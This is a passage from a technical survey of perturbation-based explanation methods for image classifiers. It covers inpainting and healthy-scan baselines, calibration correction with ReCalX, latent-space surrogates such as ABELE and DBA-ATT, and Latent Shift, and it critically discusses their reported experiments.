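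Exact inversion guarantees that the unmasked image comes back intact, but it doesn't guarantee anything about masked images. A photograph with noise in place of most of its wavelet coefficients is off-manifold, just like one with a grey patch. Kolek and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a network that filled the gaps realistically could hide the features the classifier needs by guessing them from context. The choice of replacement still affects the explanation, and they found the pictures much less meaningful when they used zeros instead of noise.

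Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, some of whom also developed CartoonX, found the blurry areas in its pictures hard to interpret. Their method, ShearletX, presented in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022), adds a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation, which removes a smooth area unless the classifier needs it. ShearletX also replaces wavelets with shearlets, elongated patterns at many angles that represent edges more efficiently. It takes about five times as long to run as the wavelet version with the same penalty.

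They also proved that, for an idealised continuous image, multiplying the shearlet coefficients by any bounded mask cannot create an edge that the original lacked. A similar result holds for wavelets. To check this on real photographs, they counted the edge pixels that appear in an explanation but not in the image, and divided by the number of edge pixels in the image. On 500 ImageNet photographs, this "hallucination score" was very high for pixel masks without smoothness constraints, one of which added a new barn shape to a picture of a barn. The score was low for the wavelet and shearlet methods, and close to zero for smooth pixel masks, which can hardly create edges.

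The theorem covers the picture shown to the user, in which masked coefficients shrink towards zero. During the search, the classifier receives a different picture, whose masked coefficients contain noise that can add edges anywhere. A learned decoder has no such guarantee even for the picture shown to the user, because changing one entry of its code can change the whole image and add edges that were not in the photograph.

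## Filling masked pixels with generated content

One way to keep a decoder from altering the whole image is to mask pixels instead of latent codes and use the generative model only to fill the masked pixels. The visible pixels stay unchanged, so the model's errors affect only the masked region, which would otherwise be filled with grey or a blur.

### Healthy replacements for medical scans

In *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to classifiers that tell diseased scans from healthy ones. "Deleting" part of a scan has no obvious meaning, so they define deleting a pathology as replacing it with a healthy-looking equivalent generated by a VAE. A VAE trained only on healthy scans has not learned to generate lesions. Given a diseased scan $x$, it should produce something close to the nearest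 healthy scan $x_h$, which serves as the replacement value in the deletion game. The resulting mask marks the smallest region that has to become healthy for the disease score to drop sharply. In healthy tissue $x$ and $x_h$ are nearly the same, so masking there changes little. Filling with a constant value would change the image everywhere, and blurring a large bright lesion may leave a bright smudge that still looks like disease. The method gave better results than four established ones on OCT images, which show the retina in cross-section, and on MRI scans of brain lesions.

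The choice of replacement also affects whether an explanation can reveal that a classifier learned the wrong thing. Suppose all the diseased training scans came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, and the classifier learned to tell the two scanners apart. A VAE trained only on the healthy scans would fill any masked region with the texture of the healthy scans' scanner. The disease score would then fall even when the mask covers healthy tissue, which should make a user suspicious. If the VAE had learned from both scanners and copied the texture of each input, masking the lesion would hardly lower the score, and the user would have no sign that the classifier relied on the scanner.

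Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, use generated healthy scans without a mask. They work with Integrated Gradients, which compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $b$ and gives pixel $i$ the value

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi_c\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

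These values add up to $\Phi_c(x) - \Phi_c(b)$. The usual baseline is a black image, which makes the first factor zero wherever the scan is black. This is a serious fault when dark regions are evidence of a disorder. A collapsed lung can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray, and some disorders show up as missing pressure in manometry, which maps the pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing.

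To obtain a better baseline, Geiger and colleagues encode the scan with a VAE and move the code by gradient descent until the classifier scores the decoded image 0.99 for "normal" or 50 steps have passed. They also try a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class. The diffusion model does not use the classifier, so it cannot simply find changes that fool the classifier. The table gives the share of the attribution outside the region outlined as diseased, so lower is better.

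| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Healthy version from the VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version from the diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The VAE helps most on manometry and does no better than a blur on chest X-rays. In the classifier's feature space, its chest images were at a distance of 388 from real healthy scans, hardly closer than the diseased scans at 414. The distance between two sets of healthy scans was 21. On brain MRI, the VAE reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

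A decoded baseline also differs from the scan wherever the VAE reconstructs it badly. When Geiger and colleagues used as the explanation the plain difference between the scan and its VAE counterpart, 87 to 97 percent of that difference fell outside the outlined region. Integrated Gradients suppresses much of this error because it weights each difference by the classifier's sensitivity to it, but an error in a texture that the classifier relies on would still appear in the explanation.

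Overlap with an outline measures how plausible a map is, but the classifier may have used other evidence. Geiger and colleagues took the map from the black baseline, erased everything outside the outline, and removed image pixels in order of their remaining attributions. By the overlap measure this map contains no false attributions, yet removing its top pixels did not reliably lower the classifier's confidence faster than removing the top pixels of other maps. Either the classifier uses evidence outside the outline or the replacement values disturb it, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations. A more convincing result comes from healthy brain scans into which they inserted a tumour-shaped object. Each untouched scan is the exact healthy counterpart of the altered one, and the maps worsened steadily as the baseline differed more from it.

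### Inpainting photographs

An ordinary photograph has no healthy version. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead ask what score the classifier would give if it had not seen the hidden pixels $x_r$. The answer is an average over everything that could have been there, given the visible pixels $x_{\setminus r}$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\bigr].$$

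Nobody knows the true distribution of the hidden pixels, so the FIDO method samples their values from an inpainter, a generative model trained to fill holes in images. FIDO solves the preservation game through the Bernoulli relaxation, filling in the pixels hidden by each binary mask it draws. The final probabilities of keeping each pixel form the saliency map, which takes about a minute to compute. Binary masks suit an inpainter because its input must specify which pixels are missing. When Chang and colleagues thresholded Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks and gave them to the same inpainter, the result depended heavily on the threshold.

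One study compared six kinds of replacement for masked pixels on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The last kind in the table comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

| Replacement in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
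| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of visible neighbours | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE inpainter | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN inpainter | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The localisation error is the share of photographs in which the smallest box around the salient pixels fails to match the box that people drew around the object. The saliency metric is computed by cropping the photograph to the same box, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it. If the box covers a share $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the crop a score of $p$, the metric is $\log\max(a, 0.05) - \log p$. It is low when a small crop is enough for a confident prediction.

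The GAN scores best on the saliency metric but worst on matching the human boxes. Chang and colleagues did not expect their maps to match these boxes, because FIDO with the GAN marks few pixels and sometimes marks context. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, it highlights part of the net around the fish. Their reasoning is reasonable, especially since a fixed box in the centre of every photograph has an error of only 46.9 percent, lower than all but one of the variants. But the saliency metric also has a weakness, because it tests whether the crop contains enough evidence for the class, which need not be the evidence that the classifier used in the full photograph.

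In a further test, Chang and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and let the GAN fill them in. The GAN version of FIDO needed the fewest pixels to lower the score by a given amount. The test favours this version because the same GAN made the maps and the fills, but the VAE version also did better than blur, average colour and random colours.

Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put the same GAN inpainter into three existing methods: a grey patch that slides across the image, LIME, and a simplified deletion game that adds pixels to the mask until the score reaches chance. Each entry in the table gives the result on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, first with the usual replacement and then with inpainting. Lower values are better throughout.

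| Method | Localisation error | Deletion metric | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.377 → 0.312 |
| LIME | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.119 → 0.116 |
| Simplified deletion game | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| FIDO with the GAN | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Inpainting improves every result, some only slightly. The localisation gain for the deletion game is about seven photographs out of 2,000, and a sliding patch with inpainting still locates objects no better than a box around the whole image. The deletion metric is the area under the curve of the classifier's score as the highest-ranked pixels are set to zero, so it relies on the kind of unnatural image that inpainting is supposed to avoid.

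The individual scores show more clearly why inpainting helps. A photograph of a freight car scored 0.832. The score dropped to 0.003 when LIME greyed out the background and left the car visible, but was 0.898 with an inpainted background. The classifier gave about a fifth of the greyed LIME images one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or a kind of mushroom, while the labels of the inpainted images were spread almost evenly. LIME's maps also varied less between random batches of 500 samples when it used the inpainter.

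In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME with a more recent inpainter called LaMa. They chose it over diffusion models because it is faster and LIME needs many altered images. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a standard network computes for two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. LaMa's images scored 6.7. The older GAN's images scored 56.5, which is worse than the 30.5 for LIME's default method, the one the GAN was meant to improve on, which fills each superpixel with its own mean colour.

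The explanations differed less than the images did. On 100 photographs, the average saliency metric was −1.63 for plain LIME, −1.64 with the GAN and −1.77 with LaMa, which improved to −1.82 when Lindl and colleagues widened each mask by three pixels. This gain is modest, because scores for the middle half of the photographs span more than one unit. The evidence for LaMa is stronger in one example, a photograph labelled "band-aid", where LaMa ranked the plaster as the most important superpixel and eight simple replacement rules all failed to.

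However, plain LIME was the most stable. Over ten runs per photograph, the agreement between rankings (1 means identical) was 0.889 for plain LIME, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with the GAN. This contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's earlier finding, perhaps because they compared inpainting with a uniform grey, which disturbs a classifier more than a superpixel's own mean colour. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting is less stable because the content of one superpixel depends on which others are hidden, and because widened masks overlap. Their results cover one classifier and mostly default settings. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 with plain LIME.

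### When the removed evidence comes back

Developers train inpainters to restore missing content, but explaining a classifier by hiding a feature requires that feature to stay missing. In the freight car photograph, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the score from 0.832 to 0.391. When the inpainter filled the same patch, it completed the car, and the score was 0.840, slightly above the original. The explanation would therefore show this part of the car as slight evidence against the label "freight car".

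A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let $a$ be the score with a feature present and $b$ the score without it, and suppose the inpainter redraws the feature with probability $q$. The average fall in the score is then

$$(1-q)(a-b).$$

Suppose a wheel adds 0.6 to the score and the inpainter redraws it 95 percent of the time, while a painted sign adds 0.1 and the inpainter never redraws it. Masking the wheel then lowers the score by 0.03 on average, and masking the sign lowers it by 0.10, so the sign appears more than three times as important although the classifier relies on it far less. The factor $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability that the inpainter redraws the object, depends on the inpainter and the rest of the photograph, not on the classifier.

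Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. Chang and colleagues' average measures what the hidden region adds to the visible ones. If the rest of the car already implies the wheel, the wheel adds almost nothing, and 0.03 is a fair answer. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier's output depends on.

An inpainting model restores a masked object most easily when the mask leaves part of it visible. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips along the boundaries of LIME's superpixels, and the few red pixels left at the edges were enough for LaMa to paint the fruit back in. Widening the mask by eight pixels covered those red pixels and made the classifier's confidence drop sharply. But a wider mask also covers some of the neighbouring superpixels, and the average saliency metric was worse with eight pixels of widening than with none.

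The choice between the preservation and deletion games also matters. Chang and colleagues prefer the preservation game because a search can succeed at the deletion game by producing artefacts that raise the score of any of the 999 other classes. But in the preservation game, the inpainter has to generate everything around the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with birds, the GAN added feathers and beaks to the background. They therefore use the deletion game, in which the inpainter replaces the object with more background, a task much closer to its training.

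To test inpainting, they removed the whole bird from 1,000 photographs and ran another classifier on the results. The classifier recognised 92.3 percent of the originals, 26.4 percent after blurring, 13.3 percent after greying out, 8.9 percent after inpainting and 4.4 percent after adding noise, though noise may disturb the classifier as well as hide the bird. Inpainting therefore seems good for removing an entire object but risky for testing its parts, which is what a saliency map usually has to do.

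It is also hard to judge an inpainter by the classifier's scores on the filled images. Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs and found that the VAE and the GAN restored the score of the correct class best. They take this as a sign that the fills look natural, because they assume that random removal should leave the object recognisable. But an inpainter would also do well on this test if it redrew the hidden evidence.

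A VAE trained on healthy scans has an advantage in filling masked pixels because it should be unable to reproduce a lesion. It loses this advantage if its latent code is long enough to encode the lesion, because it can then copy the lesion into the "healthy" version.

### Recalibrating the classifier instead

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, keep the grey patch or the blur and correct the classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a class with probability 0.8, that class is right 80 percent of the time. Masking tends to destroy this property, and how badly depends on how much of the image is hidden. Their method, ReCalX, therefore sorts masks into bins by the share of hidden features and fits a correction for each bin. In the experiments it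 used 200 labelled images with ten random masks each per bin. If $u_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ for the masked image, the corrected probability is

$$\frac{\exp(u_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature of that bin. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more so.

The argument for this rests on a decomposition. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which seeing the features in $S$ lowers the classifier's average loss, compared with seeing none of them. Decker and colleagues show that

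$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(P_Y \Vert \Phi_\emptyset) + I(\Phi_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(\Phi_S).$$

The first term does not depend on $S$. The second is the information that the masked predictions $\Phi_S$ carry about the true label $Y$, and the third is their calibration error. A feature set can therefore look unimportant just because the classifier is badly calibrated when only those features are visible. ReCalX reduces the third term without changing the second.

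They also give a bound for single explanations, but it is too loose to be of much use. With probability $1-\delta$, the mean squared error of an explanation is at most twice the worst calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}$. At 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is about 4.9. Two Shapley values for a class probability can differ by at most 2, so their squared difference is at most 4 and any explanation would satisfy the bound.

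With blacked-out regions, ReCalX lowered the worst calibration error of a ResNet-50 across masking levels from 0.418 to 0.013. A single temperature fitted to intact images lowered it only to 0.181, and increased the error for a vision transformer. The maps from LIME and two other methods also changed less when the image changed slightly. Evidence that the maps are more faithful is weaker, because Decker and colleagues tested faithfulness on tabular data, by removing the top features and retraining the model. Removing the three features that ReCalX ranked highest in an electricity dataset raised the loss by 33 percent, compared with 24 percent for the original ranking. For images, their earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), reports better agreement with where people look, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

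ReCalX adds nothing to the image, so it cannot restore the evidence that masking removes. It assumes that masking distorts the classifier's confidence but not its ranking of the classes. When Jain and colleagues removed patches from an image of a flatworm, the classifier labelled it "crossword puzzle". After recalibration it would still predict that class, with a different confidence. The linear correction of Sridhar and colleagues goes further, because it can change the predicted class. ReCalX also uses one temperature for all masks of about the same size, although hiding a third of the sky and hiding a third of a face are unlikely to affect a classifier equally.

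Inpainting does not change the classifier, but it relies on a second model, whose biases affect the explanation. It tends to understate the importance of features the inpainter can reconstruct, while a grey patch may overstate the importance of whatever it covers. If a region matters under recalibrated grey patches but not under inpainting, the inpainter may have redrawn the evidence, or the patch itself may have disrupted the classifier. Inspecting the inpainted images can show whether the inpainter restored the feature.

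## ABELE: rules and example images from a latent space

*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduces ABELE, short for Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars. ABELE varies the whole image, whereas masking and inpainting remove parts of it. Like LIME, it fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's outputs on variations of the input. The variations are images decoded from nearby latent codes, and the surrogate is a decision tree over the entries of the code. The user receives a few example images and a saliency map. ABELE needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works for classifiers without gradients, such as random forests.

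### From code to rule to picture

ABELE uses an adversarial autoencoder, which trains a discriminator alongside the encoder and decoder. The discriminator learns to distinguish the codes of real images from random draws from a fixed prior, while the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator misclassifies as draws from the prior. This makes the distribution of codes roughly match the prior, as in a VAE.

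Let $\Phi(x)$ now be the class that the classifier assigns to $x$, rather than a score. ABELE encodes the input as $z = E(x)$ and generates a set $H$ of codes near $z$ with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines codes over many rounds and keeps the ones that best meet a criterion. $H$ must include some codes whose decoded images have the same class as $x$ and some whose decoded images do not. ABELE discards any code that the discriminator scores below 0.5, then decodes the others and classifies the resulting images. Finally, it fits a tree $c$ so that $c(h)$ matches $\Phi(D(h))$ for as many codes $h$ in $H$ as possible.

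The tree sorts codes by comparing one entry at a time with a threshold. The conditions along the path that $z$ follows form the decision rule. For a counterfactual rule, ABELE looks for the path to another class that breaks as few of those conditions as possible. Russo, Metta and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios*, who developed a faster successor called POEM, give the example of the code $(0.8, -0.34, 0.58, -0.13)$ and the rule

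$$z_1 < 1.3, \quad z_2 > -0.45, \quad z_3 \ge 0.60 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{another class}.$$

The code already meets the first two conditions, so POEM only has to raise the third entry to 0.64 and decode the result. ABELE instead draws random codes, keeps those that satisfy the rule and pass the discriminator, and decodes them. Codes that satisfy the decision rule give examples of the same class, and those that satisfy a counterfactual rule give counterexamples. For a handwritten nine, one example looked much like a four but had a closed upper loop. A counterexample had a gap in the loop, and the classifier labelled it a four.

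The saliency map comes from the examples of the same class. For each pixel $i$ it takes the median difference between the input and the decoded examples:

$$s_i = \operatorname{median}_h \bigl(x_i - D(h)_i\bigr).$$

Guidotti and colleagues interpret values near zero as areas that must stay the same for the image to keep its class, and large positive or negative values as areas that may change. Their reading of large values is sound for changes like those in the examples, but their reading of values near zero is too strong. The corners of MNIST digits are nearly always black, so the decoder produces black corners and the map marks them as essential, even if they don't affect the classifier's output. The differences also include the reconstruction error, which has nothing to do with the classifier.

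### Why the code has to be short

A tree over pixels would be unreadable, and so would a deep tree over a long code. A long code is also hard to sample. Trying every combination of three values per entry takes 81 codes for four entries, 43 million for sixteen, and about $10^{122}$ for 256. A tree needs far fewer samples than a full grid, but when the code has many entries and the neighbourhood is sparse, some entries will separate the classes by chance, and the tree may split on them.

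ABELE needed a longer code for photographs of skin lesions. For images of 224×224 pixels, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, chose 256 entries as a compromise between reconstruction error, image quality and the amount of computation. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, report that short codes made the images too blurry and too much alike. Ordinary training also failed because the autoencoder kept producing the same few pictures, so the researchers had to start with images of 7×7 pixels and double the size in stages.

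For one harmless mole, the decision rule had six conditions, on entries 7, 99, 137, 225, 238 and 255 of the code. Under the counterfactual rule, the class becomes basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, if entry 7 is at most −1.01. These rules are short, but nobody knows what entry 7 means, and Metta and colleagues concede that the rules offer "no accessible information to the human". In practice, ABELE uses the tree internally to choose which images to decode.

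### Experiments on small images

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, explaining a random forest and a neural network for each dataset. The networks classified 92 to 99 percent of test images correctly. The random forests were nearly as accurate on digits, at 97 percent, but reached only 46 percent on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained the autoencoders on 80 percent of each test set and evaluated the explanations on the rest.

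Two of the measures ask how much a saliency map changes when the image changes slightly. Both are the largest value of

$$\frac{\lVert s' - s \rVert}{\lVert x' - x \rVert}$$

over images $x'$ close to $x$, where $s'$ is the map for $x'$. For coherence, $x'$ is another real image, and for stability it is a copy of $x$ with random noise. Lower is better for every error and coherence figure in the table, and the coherence figures are for the neural networks.

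| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the code | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Reconstruction error, training images | 39.80 | 27.41 | 20.26 |
| Reconstruction error, held-out images | 43.64 | 30.15 | 45.12 |
| Coherence, ABELE | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.575 |
| Coherence, LIME | 1.475 | 1.618 | 1.919 |
| Coherence, Integrated Gradients | 0.789 | 0.561 | 0.532 |
| Coherence, plain gradient | 0.391 | 0.413 | 0.471 |

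The reconstruction errors are root mean squares, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, so the typical error on held-out digits is about a sixth of the full range. On CIFAR-10 the error is more than twice as high on held-out images as on the 8,000 training images, which suggests that the autoencoder overfitted.

ABELE's maps change about a quarter to a third as much as LIME's. The stability figures are almost the same as the coherence figures, and the gap is similar for random forests (0.371 against 1.451 on noisy MNIST digits). But LIME is a weak baseline on such small images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) notes that methods that first segment the image work poorly at low resolution. The plain gradient, a much simpler method, is steadier than ABELE on two of the three datasets.

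A steady map is not necessarily faithful either, since a map that never changed would get a perfect score for steadiness. Guidotti and colleagues credit ABELE's steadiness to the autoencoder, because autoencoders also remove noise from images. But if a classifier reacts to that noise, filtering it out makes the explanation steady by removing some of the evidence the classifier used.

Fidelity is the share of codes in $H$ for which the surrogate and the classifier agree. ABELE's tree had higher fidelity than LIME's linear model for the random forests, while LIME did slightly better for the neural networks, with more variation from image to image. The comparison is hard to interpret because each surrogate is evaluated on different neighbours. The tree predicts labels of decoded images, while the linear model predicts labels of greyed ones, which may be harder.

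A further test masked the pixels with the lowest saliency values and checked whether the class stayed the same. ABELE performed best on CIFAR-10 with every masking colour. On MNIST it did well with white or grey but badly with black, which disrupts the image least because it matches the background. The test also fits poorly with how Guidotti and colleagues interpret their maps. The areas they call essential have values near zero, while the highest values belong to strokes that the examples lack, so the test masks the supposedly optional strokes last.

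They had no human subjects, so they tested the example images by giving each unseen picture the label of its nearest example. With up to four examples, ABELE's images worked better than real images picked by two standard selection methods, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. This shows that a few decoded images can represent a class well, which is useful but doesn't explain why the classifier chose that class.

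ABELE is slow. Russo and colleagues measured average times of 230 to 335 seconds per explanation, mostly spent generating the neighbourhood. POEM computes 5,000 trees in advance and reuses the tree of a nearby image if the new image has the same class, falls within that image's neighbourhood and follows the same path through the tree. This reduced the time by 83 to 96.5 percent.

### ALIME and the local decision boundary

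*ALIME* (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) makes a smaller change to LIME, using an autoencoder only to decide which samples count as close to the input. The method draws a large set of random points once, in the original feature space, and encodes them. To explain an input, it selects the points whose codes lie nearest to the input's code, gives closer points more weight and fits a linear model on the original features. ALIME never decodes anything, so the decoder can't distort the classifier's inputs. But the classifier still has to label random points that may be far from the data manifold.

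Shankaranarayana and Runje compared ALIME with LIME on three tables of patient data, not on images. ALIME's linear model fitted the classifier better on all three, and its coefficients varied less over ten runs. This suggests that latent distance measures similarity better than distance between raw features. The gain might be larger for images, since shifting an object by a few pixels changes many pixel values but may hardly change the image's latent code. Unnatural samples would probably also be a worse problem for images.

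*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) can sample near the input's code in a VAE and decode the samples, as ABELE does, but it then fits a linear model to the decoded pixels. Its explanation is a saliency map, so the entries of the code don't need to be interpretable. However, when the code is short, the decoded pixels vary together in only a few ways, so many different sets of pixel weights fit the classifier equally well. The map then depends partly on which set the fitting procedure returns.

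Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, also use latent samples but express the explanation in words. Their method, DBA-ATT, explains a two-class classifier by studying the nearest part of its decision boundary, where the predicted class switches. They argue that a person refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision, not what would have lowered the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61.

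DBA-ATT finds the training images of the opposite class whose codes are nearest to $z$, and searches along the straight line from $z$ to each of those codes. At every step it decodes the midpoint, classifies the image and keeps the half of the line in which the class switches. The switching point closest to $z$ becomes the centre of a new sample. For each attribute the user cares about, such as "smile", a logistic regression trained on annotated images predicts from the code whether the attribute is present. Its coefficients give a direction in latent space, and DBA-ATT spreads its samples along these directions. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the class from the attributes, and the model's weights are the explanation.

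Named attributes remove one reason for keeping the code short. The VAE for face photographs had a code with 100 entries, but the explanation had only nine weights, each with a name. But someone had to annotate 9,000 images, and the explanation can only include attributes that someone thought of. Attributes can also be mixed up. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that if all the men in the annotated images have short hair, the direction for "male" will also stand for short hair.

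To measure how much the focus on the boundary contributes, they built a baseline called LIME-ATT. It uses the same VAE and attributes, but draws random codes, weights them by their distance from $z$ and fits the linear model to the classifier's probabilities. They compared the methods on artificial pictures of flowers, for which they knew the rule that determines the class. Five numbers, such as petal length and colour, determine each picture, and the rule consists of two linear inequalities in these numbers. The classifier, a neural network, classified 98.75 percent of test images correctly, so it must have learned something close to this rule.

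Over 50 flowers, the weights from DBA-ATT had an average similarity of 0.925 to one of the two true inequalities, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.719 for LIME-ATT. Moving the code in the direction of the explanation changed the class after a distance of 0.6 for DBA-ATT and 1.0 for LIME-ATT. The surrogates' fidelity scores, 97.0 percent for DBA-ATT and 21.7 percent for LIME-ATT, are not comparable because the first is a share of correct labels and the second is a share of explained variance.

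On face photographs, where the classifier had to pick out smiling women, the advantage in distance almost disappeared (2.0 against 2.1). Both methods showed that the classifier relied on sex and smiling. It also relied on open mouths and blur, which it should have ignored. A saliency map could not have shown the effect of blur, because blur has no location.

### Decoded images and the original

All these surrogates except ALIME's learn from decoded images. ABELE's fidelity score compares $c(h)$ with $\Phi(D(h))$. Neither term contains the original image, so a tree can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about that image.

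The four-pixel image $(0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6)$ from the rate-distortion section is an example. Its code consists of the means of its two pixel pairs, so the third and fourth pixels are equal in every decoded image. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if the fourth pixel is brighter than the third and "no" otherwise. It outputs "yes" for the original and "no" for every decoded image, so a tree that always predicts "no" has 100 percent fidelity on the decoded images.

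Classifying the reconstruction can reveal this failure. Vlassopoulos and colleagues call an image label-stable if its reconstruction keeps its class, and consider it hopeless to explain a decision with the VAE if it doesn't. With ordinary training, only 74 percent of the flower pictures were label-stable. Adding a penalty for changes in the classifier's output made the latent space less suitable for linear models, so they trained the VAE as usual and kept the version from the training round whose reconstructions best preserved the classifier's probabilities. This raised the share to 90 percent; for faces it was 91 percent. They evaluated the methods only on label-stable images, so their results leave out about one image in ten. Guidotti and colleagues report no such figure for ABELE, although the reconstruction errors in their table are large enough that one is needed.

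Label stability is also a weak guarantee, because the classifier may give the reconstruction the same class as the original for a different reason. Suppose the classifier outputs "yes" when $x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_4 - x_3)$ is above 1. The original scores 3.8 and its reconstruction 1.8, so the label is stable, and a tree can correctly learn that darkening the first two pixels changes the class of decoded images. But swapping the last two pixels of the original lowers its score to −0.2, which also changes its class. The tree predicts no change here because the swap does not change the code.

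This kind of loss seems small for the flower pictures. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment on the five underlying numbers, without images, a VAE or a trained classifier, the similarity to the true rule rose only from 0.925 to 0.998. But these pictures have just five sources of variation, and a code of ten entries has room for all of them. Faces are harder to reconstruct, and VAE reconstructions tend to be blurry, so the classifier's apparent sensitivity to blur may partly come from the images it received. Testing the classifier on real photographs before and after blurring them would settle the question.

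The discriminator offers little protection because it compares codes with the prior and does not check the decoded image or the original. It is also unreliable at assessing codes. In Russo and colleagues' MNIST experiment, real digits had a mean discriminator score of 0.349 and a median of 0.310, so more than half of them would fail the 0.35 threshold set for generated codes. The filter may even get worse as training succeeds, because once the encoder's codes are indistinguishable from samples of the prior, the discriminator's accuracy falls to chance.

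People may not notice the problem from the pictures. One of POEM's counterexamples had the label "T-shirt" but looked like trousers. Either the classifier confuses the two, or the decoder produced an odd image for which the classifier's output means little, and we can't tell which from the picture alone. In the skin lesion survey by Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 156 people rated their confidence in the classifier's diagnoses before and after seeing ABELE's examples. Average confidence rose from 67.7 to 77.1 percent. The largest rise, 21.95 percent, was for the only image that the classifier had misdiagnosed.

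## Latent Shift and its diffusion-based successors

ABELE must sample many codes around the input because it uses only the classifier's labels. If the classifier's gradients are available, they give the direction in latent space that changes the score fastest, so no sampling is needed. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) uses this direction to explain chest X-ray classifiers. Its method, Latent Shift, moves the whole code along the gradient instead of masking parts of it, and decodes an image at each of several points along the way. The images form a short animation, in which an enlarged heart might shrink as the classifier's score for that condition falls.

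### Following the gradient

Let $\Phi(x)$ be a score again, here between 0 and 1 for one disease. Latent Shift encodes the image as $z = E(x)$ and computes

$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial \Phi(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda).$$

The method computes the gradient only once, at $z$, so all the shifted codes lie on a straight line. If $g$ is this gradient, a small shift changes the score by about $\lambda \lVert g \rVert^2$, so the score rises when $\lambda$ is positive and falls when it is negative. The autoencoder and the classifier only have to be differentiable and are trained separately, so one autoencoder can serve several classifiers.

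Following the gradient in pixel space would produce an adversarial example, a change too faint to see that still alters the score. Cohen and colleagues want the opposite, a visible and meaningful change, and rely on the decoder to provide it. The chain rule shows how this works. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's pixels with respect to the entries of the code, then for a small shift

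$$x'_\lambda - x'_0 \approx \lambda\, J J^{\top}\, \nabla \Phi(x'_0),$$

where $\nabla \Phi$ is the classifier's gradient in pixels. Multiplying by $J J^{\top}$ removes every part of that gradient that the decoder cannot draw. This eliminates invisible speckle, but it also eliminates real evidence that the decoder cannot draw. In the four-pixel example from the rate-distortion section, the decoder cannot make the last two pixels differ, so the gradient of $10(x_4 - x_3)$ with respect to the code is zero and the animation would stand still for every $\lambda$.

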